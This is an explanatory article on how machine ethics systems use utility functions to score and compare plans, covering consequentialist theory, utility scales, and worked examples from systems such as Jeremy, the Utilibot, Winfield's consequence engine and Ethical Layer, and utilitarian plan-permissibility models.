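# Utility functions in machine ethics: how an artificial agent scores and compares plans by their consequences

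## What does it mean for a machine to rank plans by their consequences?

Machine ethics is the branch of artificial intelligence research concerned with how machines ought to behave towards people. It differs from computer ethics, which deals with what people do with computers. A home robot may have to decide which of two residents to help first, and a self-driving car has to decide how much room to leave a cyclist. People would judge such decisions morally if a human made them, and researchers in machine ethics try to build some of that judgement into the machine. They do this with a machine ethics module, which checks possible actions against a moral standard before the machine carries one out.

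Philosophers disagree about how to judge whether an act is right. Deontologists ask whether it follows certain rules or duties, whatever its consequences, and virtue ethicists look first at the character of the person acting. Consequentialists hold that the rightness of an act depends only on its consequences. This view has particularly appealed to engineers. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of the research, attributes the appeal partly to the view's history in economics and partly to the popularity of utility functions in machine learning. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes, so a machine can compare any two outcomes by comparing their numbers.

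### From consequentialism to act utilitarianism

Consequentialism alone does not specify which results matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* gives the example of a theory on which an act is right if it increases the number of goats in Texas. The theory is absurd, but it is consequentialist because only results determine whether an act is right. A robot with a goat-counting utility function would be consequentialist in the same minimal sense.

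Act utilitarianism, which goes back to Jeremy Bentham in the late eighteenth century, holds that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total well-being, counting everyone equally. To apply it, one adds up the good an act does to everybody, subtracts the bad, and compares the result with that of every other available act. The slogan "the greatest happiness of the greatest number" is slightly inaccurate, because an act can benefit most people and still lower the total. If an act gives nine people one unit of well-being each and takes twenty from a tenth, the total falls by eleven, and an act utilitarian would prefer to do nothing.

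Critics have long objected that nobody could work out every consequence of every act for every person. Most consequentialists reply that they meant the principle as the standard that makes a decision right or wrong, not as a method for making decisions. Similarly, the laws of physics govern the flight of a golf ball even though the golfer calculates no forces. Utilitarians often add that most people should not attempt the calculation, because they would get it wrong and do harm. This reply is much less help to someone building a robot that ranks plans by their consequences, because the robot does use the principle as a method and will act on its mistakes in calculation.

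The robot also has to rank plans by their predicted consequences. In one of the encyclopedia's cases, Alice buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home, and the teenager dies in a freak accident on the way. Some consequentialists judge acts by what actually happens, and they call Alice's act wrong but blameless. Others judge by what she foresaw or could have foreseen, and find nothing wrong with it. The robot needs predictions under either view, because it has to choose a plan before the actual consequences occur.

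### Two meanings of "utility"

The word "utility" causes confusion here because it has two technical meanings. Broome (1999), in *‘Utility’*, traces how its meaning changed. In plain English it means usefulness. Bentham narrowed it to an object's tendency to produce benefit or happiness. Later economists used it for the good that the object produces, so a person's utility came to mean her own well-being.

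Economists then gave the word a second sense, in which utility is a number that represents a preference. One option has more utility for a person than another if and only if she prefers it, whether or not it makes her better off. A woman who gives up a holiday to nurse a sick friend prefers nursing to the holiday, so nursing has the higher utility in this sense, though she may well be worse off for it.

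Confusing utility as a representation of preferences with utility as a person's good leads to mistakes. Broome gives an example about risk in *Lessons from economics*. Suppose the value of a day to someone is the number of hours she spends on an activity she enjoys. If the numbers that represent her preferences among gambles also measured her good, then one hour for certain would have to be exactly as good for her as an even chance of two hours or none. Quite plausibly it is better, since the risk itself may be bad for her. Broome advises against using "utility" for a person's good at all. Many philosophers still use it that way, and readers of the machine ethics literature will meet both senses, sometimes on the same page.

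A machine's utility function is just a set of numbers that ranks its plans. Maximising it amounts to act utilitarianism only if each number represents the total good and harm to everyone affected, and showing that it does requires an argument.

### Rankings and amounts

How much information a utility number carries depends on its scale. On an ordinal scale, only the order matters, so an outcome scored 5 ranks above one scored 4, just as it would if it were scored 500. This is enough to pick the best of several known outcomes, but adding or averaging the numbers gives meaningless results.

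The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows that when utilities are ordinal, meaning they record only the order of outcomes, a ranking by average utility can depend on arbitrary labels. In its example, one pair of outcomes has utilities 2 and 4, another has 0 and 5, and the outcomes within each pair are equally likely. The first pair has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. Relabeling the 5 as 10 preserves the order of all four outcomes, so the new label is just as good on an ordinal scale, but it raises the second pair's average to 5 and puts that pair ahead.

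Averaging therefore needs a cardinal scale, on which the distances between the numbers carry information as well. The usual way to construct one is to offer gambles. Suppose someone likes Cardiff best as a holiday destination, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. Give Amsterdam 0 and Cardiff 1, and look for the lottery between those two that she finds exactly as attractive as a certain trip to Bangkok. If it is the lottery with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff, Bangkok sits three quarters of the way up her scale. The calculation uses expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

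3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4

The end points are arbitrary. If Amsterdam were 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok would be 4, still three quarters of the way up. Temperature scales work the same way. Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zero points and degree sizes, but the larger of two temperature differences is the same on both scales. Such a scale measures one person's preferences, but we can't tell from it whether a step on her scale is as large as a step on someone else's.

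### The parts of a consequentialist robot

An early sketch of how a machine might use such numbers came from the computer scientist James Gips (1991), in *Towards the Ethical Robot*. He proposed building a robot that reasons as a consequentialist from four components:

1. a description of how things stand at present;
2. a generator, which lists the actions open to the robot;
3. a predictor, which works out where each of those actions would lead;
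4. an evaluator, which scores how good or desirable a situation is.

The robot then picks the action that leads to the best situation. Gips thought prediction was extremely difficult, but he placed the ethics of the system in the evaluator. That seems a little too simple, because harm to a person can't lower a score if the description omits that person, and the evaluator can't rank the kindest option first if the generator never produces it.

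Gips wrote about single actions, which are often the wrong thing to score. *Ethical Approaches and Autonomous Systems* (Bench-Capon, 2019) illustrates this with the fable of the ant and the grasshopper. In summer each agent can work, which stores food, or play, which is more pleasant. Play has the better immediate result, but its bad consequence comes two steps later. In winter, an agent that played has nothing to eat and must beg from one that worked. If the worker refuses, the player dies, and if everybody played, there is no worker to ask.

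The robot needs to compare plans, which are sequences of actions leading from the present state to a final state. *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (2022) uses a formal model in which a state is a list of variables, each true or false. An action has preconditions, which must hold before the robot can take it, and effects, which change some of the variables. The model also assigns a utility to every fact and every action, with negative numbers for the morally bad ones. A strict consequentialist would normally set the utilities of actions to zero so that only the resulting facts count.

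Bench-Capon argues that a machine needs an evaluation function and a search procedure to rank plans by their consequences, just as a chess program does. Because chess programs work so well, he expects that an agent with a suitable utility function would quite probably identify consequences better than a human would. This is on the condition that the possible moves and their results are all known in advance, as they are in chess but seldom are outside such games.

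### How the weights change the choice

For the evaluator, Gips gives a general formula. The score of a situation is

∑ wᵢ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the amount of pleasure, happiness or other good that person i has in that situation, wᵢ is the weight that person i receives, and the sum runs over everyone who counts. Different ethical outlooks correspond to different weights. An egoist has a weight of 1 for himself and 0 for everyone else ("This eases the calculations", Gips remarks, "but doesn't make for a pleasant fellow"). An altruist does the reverse, with 0 for himself and a positive weight for everyone else. A utilitarian weights all people equally. Someone who finds the utilitarian sum unjust to the unfortunate can give higher weights to people who are currently worse off.

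In an invented case, a power cut on a cold night leaves Ana's home robot with one charged battery. Ben lives next door to Ana, and Carl, who is ill, lives upstairs. On a well-being scale from 0 to 10, Ana is at 6, Ben at 5 and Carl at 1. In the first plan, the robot fetches the battery and runs the heater in Ana's flat, which also warms Ben's wall a little. Ana rises to 9 and Ben to 6, while Carl stays at 1. In the second plan, the robot carries the battery upstairs to Carl's heater. Carl rises to 4, and Ana and Ben stay where they are. Because the robot acts for Ana, she counts as the "self" in the egoist's and altruist's weights.

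| Scheme | Weights (Ana, Ben, Carl) | Score: heat Ana's flat | Score: heat Carl's flat | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egoist | 1, 0, 0 | 9 | 6 | Ana's flat |
| Altruist | 0, 1, 1 | 7 | 9 | Carl's flat |
| Utilitarian | 1, 1, 1 | 16 | 15 | Ana's flat |
| Favouring the worse off | 1, 1, 2 | 17 | 19 | Carl's flat |

The robot's picture of the world and its predictions are the same in every row. The utilitarian robot ends up in Ana's flat, as the egoist one does, but only because of Ben's single point; without it the two plans would tie at 15. Carl would get the battery at any weight above 4/3, so the weight of 2 is higher than necessary. Gips gives no figure for how much more the worse off should count. A designer who wants to favour the worse off would also have to let the weight fall as Carl's condition improves, or the robot would keep favouring him after he had overtaken the others.

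The totals make sense only if the points are amounts. If they recorded only the order in which each person ranks the outcomes, Carl's 4 could just as well be an 8, since both are above 1. The utilitarian comparison would then change from 16 against 15 to 16 against 19.

### Who supplies the function

On Bench-Capon's account, the designer has to choose these numbers. Bench-Capon deliberately uses a weak notion of an ethical agent, one that behaves in a way people would consider ethical in a human being. The agent need not do any moral reasoning. It receives a utility function and tries to maximise it, while the designer is responsible for choosing the function and for how the agent calculates consequences. Current systems fit this description. For example, *Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) describes a "utilitarian" rescue agent whose formula, written by the researchers,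 credits 100 points for a rescued victim and deducts 100 for a dead one.

The makers are also responsible for the agent's model of the world. Bench-Capon imagines that the grasshopper turns up in winter with a gun. An ant whose model doesn't include guns will follow its calculations, refuse her the food and get shot. A person would see the gun and reconsider, but this adaptability is much harder to build into software. When such an agent does harm, its makers can produce the model, the utility function and the search method to show that it maximised its expected utility. That explains what the agent did but doesn't justify it, and Bench-Capon doubts that many people would accept it as an excuse.

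### Good, persons and sums

According to *Types of Utilitarianism*, utilitarian theories share four elements: consequentialism, welfarism, impartiality and aggregationism. The last three are the utilitarian's answers to questions that the designer of any agent that ranks plans by their consequences has to settle: what counts as good, whose good counts, and how to combine the amounts.

Bentham thought that what is good is pleasure and the absence of pain. Opponents cite the experience machine, an imaginary device that gives its users a lifetime of pleasant illusions. Many people would refuse to use it, which suggests that they value real friends and real achievements as well as pleasant feelings. Other utilitarians count the satisfaction of preferences, but they must then decide how to treat preferences based on mistakes, such as a man's preference for drinking a glass of acid that he thinks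 is beer. Pluralists also count goods such as knowledge, freedom or fairness, and must weigh them all against each other. The choice among these views determines what pᵢ measures and therefore what a robot must predict. Gips saw a "tremendous problem of measurement" here, since it is unclear how to predict happiness in units that can be added across people.

Before weighting anyone's good, a designer must decide whose good counts. Gips asks about strangers, foreigners, people in terminal comas, fetuses, whales and robots. A being that the designer leaves out has in effect a weight of zero, however badly a plan treats it. The written "constitution" for a consequentialist agent in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) doesn't settle this. It defines the right action as the one with the best outcomes, given a theory of value and a scope of moral concern that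 somebody must specify.

The plain sum is the best-known way to combine the amounts, but not the only one. Some consequentialists use the average per person, which ranks plans the same way as the total when the population is fixed but can rank them differently when a plan affects how many people will exist. Egalitarians object to both methods because they care how the good is distributed, and they may prefer a slightly smaller total if everyone has nearly the same amount. No set of fixed weights can express that concern. For an egalitarian, the value of an extra point for Ben depends on how well off his neighbours are, but a weighted sum adds the same amount to the score whether they are thriving or destitute.

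## How have built systems turned good and bad outcomes into numbers?

Gips's weighted sum needs a number for each person's good, and he left open where a robot would get it. Later designers have used estimates of people's pleasure, a patient's pulse and temperature, or the distance between a small robot and a danger zone. Anything they didn't measure has no effect on the score.

### Jeremy's arithmetic

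In 2004 Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen presented a program that carries out the act utilitarian's calculation. They called it Jeremy, after Bentham. For every available action, Jeremy needs to know how many people the action affects. It also needs to know how intense each person's pleasure or displeasure will be, on a scale from -2 to 2, how many days it will last and how probable it is. The program multiplies the three numbers for each person and adds up the products:

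total net pleasure = ∑ (intensity × duration × probability)

The right action is the one with the highest total.

Suppose a family is deciding whether to bring a frail grandmother to her grandson's noisy birthday party. Her visit would delight him for a day if he has recovered from his cold, but the party might exhaust her for three days.

| Person | Intensity | Days | Probability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
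| Grandson | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Grandmother | -1 | 3 | 0.4 | -1.2 |
| Total | | | | -0.2 |

If staying at home scores 0, the grandmother should stay at home. But if the probability of exhaustion is 0.3 instead of 0.4, her product becomes -0.9, the total rises to 0.1, and she should go. Few families could tell which probability is correct.

The scale also limits how bad anything can be. A day in agony counts at most twice as heavily as a day rated -1, and two days at -1 are as bad as one day at -2. These trade-offs are moral assumptions, and the program applies them to every case.

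The Andersons regarded finding the numbers as a separate problem, which a human utilitarian would also face. They thought a machine that was given the numbers could follow act utilitarianism at least as well as a person, because people tend to estimate instead of doing the arithmetic, favour themselves and those close to them, and overlook some of their options.

The Andersons still came to prefer the philosopher W. D. Ross's theory to act utilitarianism, which can sacrifice one person's rights for a greater total good. Act utilitarianism also considers only future consequences, so Jeremy's formula can't account for what people deserve because of their past actions. Ross held that we have several duties, each of which binds us unless a stronger one overrides it. Some of these duties concern consequences and others concern justice and rights.

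Ross's theory has no rule for which duty wins when two conflict. The Andersons studied this problem in a medical case where a patient refuses a recommended treatment and a health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. They still gave each option numbers, but these measured how far it satisfied or violated the duties to respect the patient's autonomy, avoid harm and promote welfare. A learning program then derived a rule for conflicts from cases on which ethicists agreed, rather than simply adding up the numbers.

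### The Utilibot's vital signs

*The Utilibot Project* (Cloos, 2005) proposed a home robot that would measure a person's vital signs through a wearable sensor. Cloos chose vital signs because of a difficulty with the first of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had admitted that nobody could build a robot with the perceptual subtlety to apply concepts such as "injury" and "harm".

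Cloos's scale runs from -1000 for death to +1000 for optimal vital signs. In his example, a body temperature above 108°F (about 42°C) is fatal and scores -1000, while a high fever of 104°F might score -800. He argues that because each species has its own healthy values, the scale isn't arbitrary. That is a fair defence of the end points, but it doesn't settle the values in between. If the score fell in a straight line from +1000 at a normal 98.6°F to -1000 at 108°F, the fever would score about -150. Choosing -800 means judging that a high fever is nearly as bad as death, which temperature readings alone can't establish.

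The robot would process its measurements in four stages. A "User Network" estimates the person's health, and an "Environment Network" estimates the hazards in the home. Both are Bayesian networks, which link causes to effects and attach a probability to each link, such as that of a stroke given high blood pressure or of a fall given a wet floor. Experts and medical statistics would supply the initial probabilities, and the robot would adjust them using a health questionnaire and its own observations. A "Decision Network" then adds the robot's possible actions and the utilities of their outcomes. Finally, a planner computes a policy, which is a rule that assigns an action to every state the robot may reach.

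Cloos wanted the last stage because a decision network can find the best single action, but some tasks, such as mopping the kitchen, require a sequence of decisions. The danger depends on when the robot mops, how long the floor takes to dry and whether the user walks in while it is wet. The robot might therefore first ask whether the user will need the kitchen in the next twenty minutes.

The planner also needs numbers, called rewards, for being in particular states. During a stroke, finding the phone or the patient would earn a high reward and every other state a large penalty, so that the robot doesn't take a cautious detour. The designer picks these numbers to produce the right behaviour, not to measure anybody's health.

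The stroke example also shows how much the scores depend on the model's categories. The robot would call the emergency services, give the patient an aspirin, administer oxygen and transmit the vital signs. Cloos describes all four actions as non-threatening, but aspirin can make a stroke worse if bleeding in the brain caused it. If the network has only one category for strokes, it can't assign aspirin different utilities for strokes caused by clots and strokes caused by bleeding.

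Utilibot 1.0 would monitor only one user, so it wouldn't need to combine different people's gains and losses. Harm to a visitor who slips on the wet floor wouldn't count, although utilitarianism counts everyone's well-being. Cloos planned for version 2.0 to widen the measure of well-being by including the pleasure and pain the user reports. Version 3.0 would add a second person and borrow tools from game theory, but he doesn't say how it would weigh one person's good against the other's. Later papers on planning that cite his proposal, such as *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025), concentrate on the uncertainty of outcomes.

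### A robot that simulates its next move

*Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) implements a predictor and an evaluator on a physical robot. Its "consequence engine" simulates the robot, its surroundings and anyone nearby. Before the robot moves, the engine simulates each possible action and scores the predicted danger from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal). In the paper's introductory example, a robot and a human are both heading for a hole in the ground.

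| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Human falls into the hole |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall into the hole |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | Robot collides with the human |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Human falls into the hole |

If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot takes an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it takes the action that is least dangerous for the human. Here it moves ahead right and bumps into her, because a low-speed collision is less dangerous for her than a fall.

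The rule of Winfield and colleagues is close to lexical priority, an ordering in which a lower-ranked value counts only when plans tie on every higher-ranked one. Choosing the action with the lowest sum of the two danger scores would give the same answer in this example, since the collision totals 8 and the next best actions total 10. If the collision's danger score for the robot were 7 instead of 4, its total would be 11. A robot that minimised the sum would then let the human fall, but one that followed the rule would still save her.

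The experiments used e-pucks, small wheeled robots, and a virtual hole 60 centimetres square. The A-robot (A for Asimov) had the consequence engine. An H-robot played the human and couldn't detect the hole. The engine ran on a laptop every half second and had time to simulate about 30 possible moves, each ten seconds ahead. With so many moves, the researchers replaced the hand-written danger scores with a formula. It gave better scores to positions near the A-robot's goal and, once the simulation showed an H-robot in danger, even better scores to positions near that robot.

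When the A-robot was alone in the arena, it avoided the hole in every run. When one H-robot was heading for the hole, the A-robot left its route and drove into the H-robot's path. This triggered the H-robot's collision avoidance, which turned it away from the hole in every run.

### Two people to rescue

The researchers then sent two H-robots towards the hole from the same distance. Winfield gives the results of the 33 runs in Robohub's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014):

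| H-robots rescued | Runs |
|---|---|
| One | 16 |
| Both | 3 |
| Neither | 14 |

In 14 runs the A-robot saved neither H-robot, although it had enough time to save at least one. The videos showed it setting off towards one H-robot, detecting that the other was also in danger, and changing direction. The engine chose again every half second, and nothing in the score favoured finishing a rescue already begun. When the A-robot did succeed, it had usually detected one H-robot's danger first because of small differences in starting positions and timing.

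The team deliberately left out a rule for choosing between the two, because they thought ethicists should write it and because they wanted to test a balanced dilemma. But a utilitarian who values both lives equally faces no dilemma, since saving either one is better than saving neither. The robot needed to rank whole plans, such as "rescue the left one, then try for the right one", and stick to the plan it chose. Any fixed tie-breaking rule, even "always go left", should have saved more lives.

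### The equations of the Ethical Layer

Vanderelst and Winfield developed the idea into an "Ethical Layer", a machine ethics module that sits on top of a robot's ordinary controller, in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition* (2017). In the earlier *An architecture for ethical robots* (2016), they explain that a separate layer lets engineers inspect and test the ethics without examining the rest of the controller.

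They used two NAO robots, which are humanoids about 60 centimetres tall, and again one of them played the human. The arena had two tables, one of which the researchers designated as dangerous. The layer predicts where each robot will end up and converts its distance from the dangerous table into a safety score:

safety = 1 / (1 + e^(-10(d - 0.25)))

Here d is the distance in metres. The score is about 0.08 at the dangerous spot, 0.5 at 25 centimetres and 0.92 at half a metre, and it barely changes beyond that. Vanderelst and Winfield chose the constants 10 and 0.25 arbitrarily and report that other values give qualitatively similar results.

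The layer also records obedience, which is 1 if the robot carries out the human's order, -1 if it disregards the order and 0 if there is no order. It then calculates the desirability D of each option:

- if the human's safety is above 0.75, D = robot's safety + 0.75 × obedience;
- otherwise, D = human's safety.

Suppose the human stands at a safe distance and orders the robot to the dangerous table. Obeying scores 0.08 + 0.75 = 0.83, and going to the safe table scores about 1 - 0.75 = 0.25, so the robot obeys. Without the order, going to the dangerous table scores 0.08 and going to the safe table scores about 1, so the robot goes to the safe table.

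The formula is meant to reproduce Asimov's three laws. The first requires the robot to protect humans, the second to obey them unless that conflicts with the first, and the third to protect itself unless that conflicts with either of the others. Four experiments tested this order of priority, and the published plots show five trials of each.

| Situation | What the robot did |
|---|---|
| Its own goal is dangerous; the human stands still and gives no order | Went to the safe table |
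| The human orders it to the dangerous table | Obeyed |
| The human walks towards danger | Blocked the human's path, coming closer to the danger than the human did |
| The human orders it to the safe table, then walks towards danger | Blocked the human first, then carried out the order |

The robot behaved as the laws require in all four situations. Its top speed, more than twice that of the robot playing the human, gave it an advantage.

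The formula doesn't guarantee the first law in other situations, though. Suppose the human will stop 25 centimetres from the danger if the robot does nothing, so doing nothing scores 0.5. The robot can keep her well away, but only by ending up 10 centimetres from the danger. She would then be safe, so this option's score depends on the robot's own safety, which is 0.18. Because 0.18 is lower than 0.5, the robot would leave her in danger to protect itself. The problem didn't appear in the experiments because the robot playing the human was heading all the way to the dangerous table, where its safety would be only about 0.08.

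To avoid switching between options too often, the layer enforces the best option only if it scores at least 0.2 more than the next best. This prevents small measurement errors from causing a switch, but it wouldn't solve the problem of the two rescues, because neither option would have the required lead if saving either person scored the same.

### Changing one line

The evaluator is a very small part of such a robot, and replacing it takes little work. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016) demonstrated this with a version of the shell game, in which a player guesses which cup hides a ball. The experiment used two large buttons on the floor instead of cups. One robot played the human, and only the robot assisting it knew which button won. The assistant could go to either button, point to either button or do nothing, and it predicted that the human would go wherever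 it pointed.

The layer scored each player's predicted distance from the wrong button with the same curve as before. If q_human and q_robot are the two scores, one line of code determined the assistant's character:

- ethical: q = q_human
- competitive: q = q_robot
- aggressive: q = -q_human

In Gips's terms, the ethical robot is an altruist and the competitive robot is an egoist, while the aggressive robot gives the human a weight of -1. Each version ran three times with the human starting towards the correct button and three times with the human starting towards the wrong one. The ethical robot pointed out the correct button when the human was making a mistake and otherwise didn't interfere. The competitive robot went to the winning button whatever the human did. The aggressive robot pointed to the wrong button when the human was about to win and otherwise did nothing.

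All three versions had the same knowledge and made the same kind of predictions, so better prediction would have made the aggressive robot more harmful. Vanderelst and Winfield considered making robots verify their ethical rules with a secure server, but they doubted that this would stop a determined designer or hacker. They concluded that preventing misuse is beyond the scope of engineering and requires regulation backed by legislation. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, calls the Ethical Layer's sense of ethics "extremely fragile" because a typing error in the utility functions could also reverse the robot's priorities.

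Winfield's group later gave up the single score. In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues kept the predicted measurements separate, including each robot's distance from danger and how far the ethical robot has to walk. Explicit rules then compare the options on these measurements in order of importance. People find such rules easier to follow than a formula, and a model checker, a program that goes through every possible run of a system, can confirm that the robot always respects the order. According to *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025), Dennis and others had already worked on the problem using a programming language that lets a model checker examine consequence engines. These methods should catch Nallur's typing error, but they offer less protection against someone who deliberately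 changes the rules and also controls the checking.

### How common are utilitarian designs?

*Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) reviews 49 papers that describe 48 ethical machines. The survey includes machines that had not been built if they were described in enough detail. It classifies nine designs as purely consequentialist, 15 as purely deontological and 12 as combining several theories. Nearly all the consequentialist designs use act utilitarianism. Five of the nine are Jeremy, the Utilibot, the consequence engine, a follow-up to it, and the Ethical Layer, so the field is small.

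In Robohub's *how ethical is your ethical robot*, Winfield points out that consequentialism has a practical appeal for roboticists because a simulator can estimate consequences, whereas it is much harder to see how to build a robot that reasons from duties or virtues. Tolmeijer and colleagues caution that although designers often define utility as the number of survivors in simple dilemmas, real cases call for richer measures such as well-being, and different measures can lead to different choices.

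Many newer systems learn their behaviour by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and adjusts its policy to collect more of a numerical reward. Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, reviewed 48 papers on ethical agents of this kind. They list 11 as consequentialist, 12 as deontological and 13 as based on the values of human experts, with some papers in more than one group. The consequentialist figure is probably too high, because they used that label for papers that didn't explicitly mention rules or norms. The most common way to make an agent more ethical was to change its reward function, which 22 of the papers did. The designer's numbers then influence the agent during training but may not appear anywhere in the finished policy.

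### Systems from 2026

*A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots* (Reichert, Memon and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that scores requests using priorities set by its users. In the paper's example, the robot is guiding Alice and a small child to the bathroom in a shopping mall when Bob, who is elderly, interrupts and asks for the pharmacy. Alice and Bob have each used an app to give various groups a priority rank from 1 to 5. The robot adds up the ranks that apply to each request, once from Alice's point of view and once from Bob's.

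| Whose ranks | Alice's request (small child + urgency) | Bob's request (elderly) |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's | 4 + 3 = 7 | 2 |
| Bob's | 5 + 3 = 8 | 4 |

Alice's request wins on both sets of ranks, so the robot continues to the bathroom. To protect privacy, the robot simulates a negotiation that reveals one condition at a time, instead of comparing the totals straight away. The negotiation stops as soon as one user's ranks favour the other user's request. If Alice's side begins by mentioning the child, Bob's ranks already favour her by 5 to 4. If the negotiation ends without agreement, the robot uses a default rule such as first come, first served. In simulation, the system responded within 1.5 seconds.

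This method never adds Alice's numbers to Bob's, so it doesn't have to assume that a 4 means the same to both of them. But it does add together the ranks given by the same person, which treats an order of priority as a set of amounts. Alice gives health conditions a 5, and urgency and crowd anxiety a 3 each, so a user who is both anxious and in a hurry would outscore a user with a health condition by 6 to 5. If her top rank were 7 instead of 5, her order of priorities would be the same, but the user with the health condition would score higher, by 7 to 6.

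The agent in *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) learned to drive under a utilitarian rule of minimising casualties. When human ratings were part of its reward, it made the choice the rule required in only 42.5% of test cases. In about half the scenarios it sacrificed itself instead, because the raters had responded favourably to self-sacrifice even when another manoeuvre would have killed fewer people. When the researchers removed the ratings and trained the agent directly on the rule, its accuracy rose to 90.3%.

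## How is a whole plan scored, and how hard is that to compute?

Rosa's boiler is leaking, and her home robot can repair it only while the heating is off. Say that a warm flat is worth 3 points and a cold one -3, and that a sound boiler is worth 4 and a leaking one -4. The repair then goes like this:

| Step | Heating | Boiler | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | on (3) | leaking (-4) | -1 |
| Switch the heating off | off (-3) | leaking (-4) | -7 |
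| Repair the boiler | off (-3) | sound (4) | 1 |
| Switch the heating on | on (3) | sound (4) | 7 |

A robot that judged each action by its immediate result would never start, because the first step lowers the score from -1 to -7. For this reason, Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019) argue in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* that a utilitarian machine should judge whole plans. An early loss can be acceptable if the robot needs it to reach a better final result.

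Actions also affect one another, and their order matters, so adding up what each action would achieve by itself can give the wrong score for the plan. For example, two medicines can each help a patient but poison her in combination. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, compares a plan to a salad, where sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple may each taste excellent alone but disgusting together.

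### Facts, actions and timed events

Lindner and colleagues use a richer version of the planning model from the first section. A variable can have any finite number of possible values, not just true and false. A fact is a variable paired with one of its values, such as "boiler = leaking". An action's effects can depend on the current state, so pressing a switch can turn a lamp on if it was off and off if it was on. Doing nothing is always an available action.

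The model also contains events that the agent doesn't control. Each event is scheduled for one or more times and happens at those times if its precondition holds. If a plan ends before the last scheduled event, empty actions fill the remaining time.

The designer gives every fact a utility. The score of a plan is the sum of the utilities of all facts that are true in its final state s:

u(s) = ∑ u(f), for every fact f that is true in s

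Under the utilitarian principle, a plan is permissible if and only if no reachable state scores higher than the one the plan ends in. If several plans tie for the highest score, all are permissible.

The sum values each fact separately, so it can't directly express that the value of one fact depends on another. For example, a wheelchair and a ramp may each be of little use without the other. To express this, the designer has to add a variable, such as "can leave the house", and make sure the right actions update it.

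### The trolley problem as a planning task

In the trolley problem, which goes back to the philosopher Philippa Foot, a runaway tram is about to kill five people. A bystander can pull a lever to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. Lindner and colleagues model this with four variables: the state of the one man, the state of the five men as a group, the position of the tram and the position of the lever. The bystander can either pull the lever or do nothing. The tram's advance is an event scheduled for times 1 and 2.

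The one man's survival is worth 1 and his death -1, while the five men's survival is worth 5 and their deaths -5. The positions of the tram and the lever are worth 0.

| Time | The bystander pulls the lever | The bystander does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Lever moves to the left | Lever stays on the right |
| 1 | Tram enters the left track | Tram enters the right track |
| 2 | The one man dies | The five men die |
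| Final score | 5 - 1 = 4 | 1 - 5 = -4 |

Pulling the lever is therefore permissible and doing nothing is not. If the bystander waits until the tram has entered the right track, the lever no longer makes a difference and the score is -4 again.

The initial state scores 6 because all six people are alive. If the bystander could end her plan there, pulling the lever would be impermissible, since its score of 4 is less than 6. The empty actions prevent this by making every plan last until the tram has hit someone. The verdict therefore depends on a complete schedule. If the designer forgot the tram's second advance, everyone would still be alive at the end of both plans, so both would score 6 and be permissible.

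Each death in this model lowers a plan's score by two points, because the plan loses the point for the person being alive and loses another for the person being dead. This isn't a problem if the designer scores every fact the same way. But a designer who considers an injury half as bad as a death, and scores it as -0.5 against 0 for good health, has made it only a quarter as bad.

### Harm that heals before the end

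Rosa's flat was cold during the repair, but the final score would be 7 whether the heating was off for an hour or a week. The score can miss pleasures too. If the robot takes Rosa to the seaside and brings her home, the final state may be the same as if she had spent the day in her armchair. This is a serious omission for a utilitarian principle, because most pleasures and pains are over before the plan ends. Jeremy's formula, by contrast, multiplied each pleasure or pain by its duration.

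Lindner and colleagues leave it to the modeller to carry such facts forward. The modeller can add a fact that becomes true when the harm occurs and stays true. If "Rosa has been cold" is worth -2, the repair scores 5, which is still better than the -1 for leaving the leak alone. If it is worth -10, the repair scores -3 and becomes impermissible. A yes-or-no fact also gives a cold week the same score as a cold hour. To distinguish them, the modeller needs a variable that counts the hours up to a chosen maximum, because the list of values must be finite.

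Grandi, Lorini and colleagues (2022), in *Logic-Based Ethical Planning*, instead evaluate everything that happens during the plan. They write a robot's values in a temporal logic, a formal language with terms for "always", "eventually" and "until". Their examples include that nobody is ever in danger, and that in cold weather the robot closes external doors immediately after opening them. If the robot violates such a value halfway through the plan, it can't undo the violation later. A plan either satisfies a value or doesn't, and they acknowledge that their language is less suited to values that a plan can satisfy by degrees. For example, a plan violates "Rosa is never cold" whether she is cold for a minute or a week.

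### Good that the robot could do elsewhere

Now suppose Rosa's neighbour has fallen and is in pain, which has a value of -5. Treatment at the clinic would raise that value to 5. The robot's battery will last for the boiler or the trip to the clinic, but not both.

| Plan | Rosa's flat | Neighbour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the boiler | 7 | -5 | 2 |
| Take the neighbour to the clinic | -1 | 5 | 4 |
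| Do nothing | -1 | -5 | -6 |

Rosa has given the robot the goal of repairing the boiler. But the definition compares the repair with all reachable states, including those in which the boiler still leaks. The repair is therefore impermissible, although it is eight points better than doing nothing.

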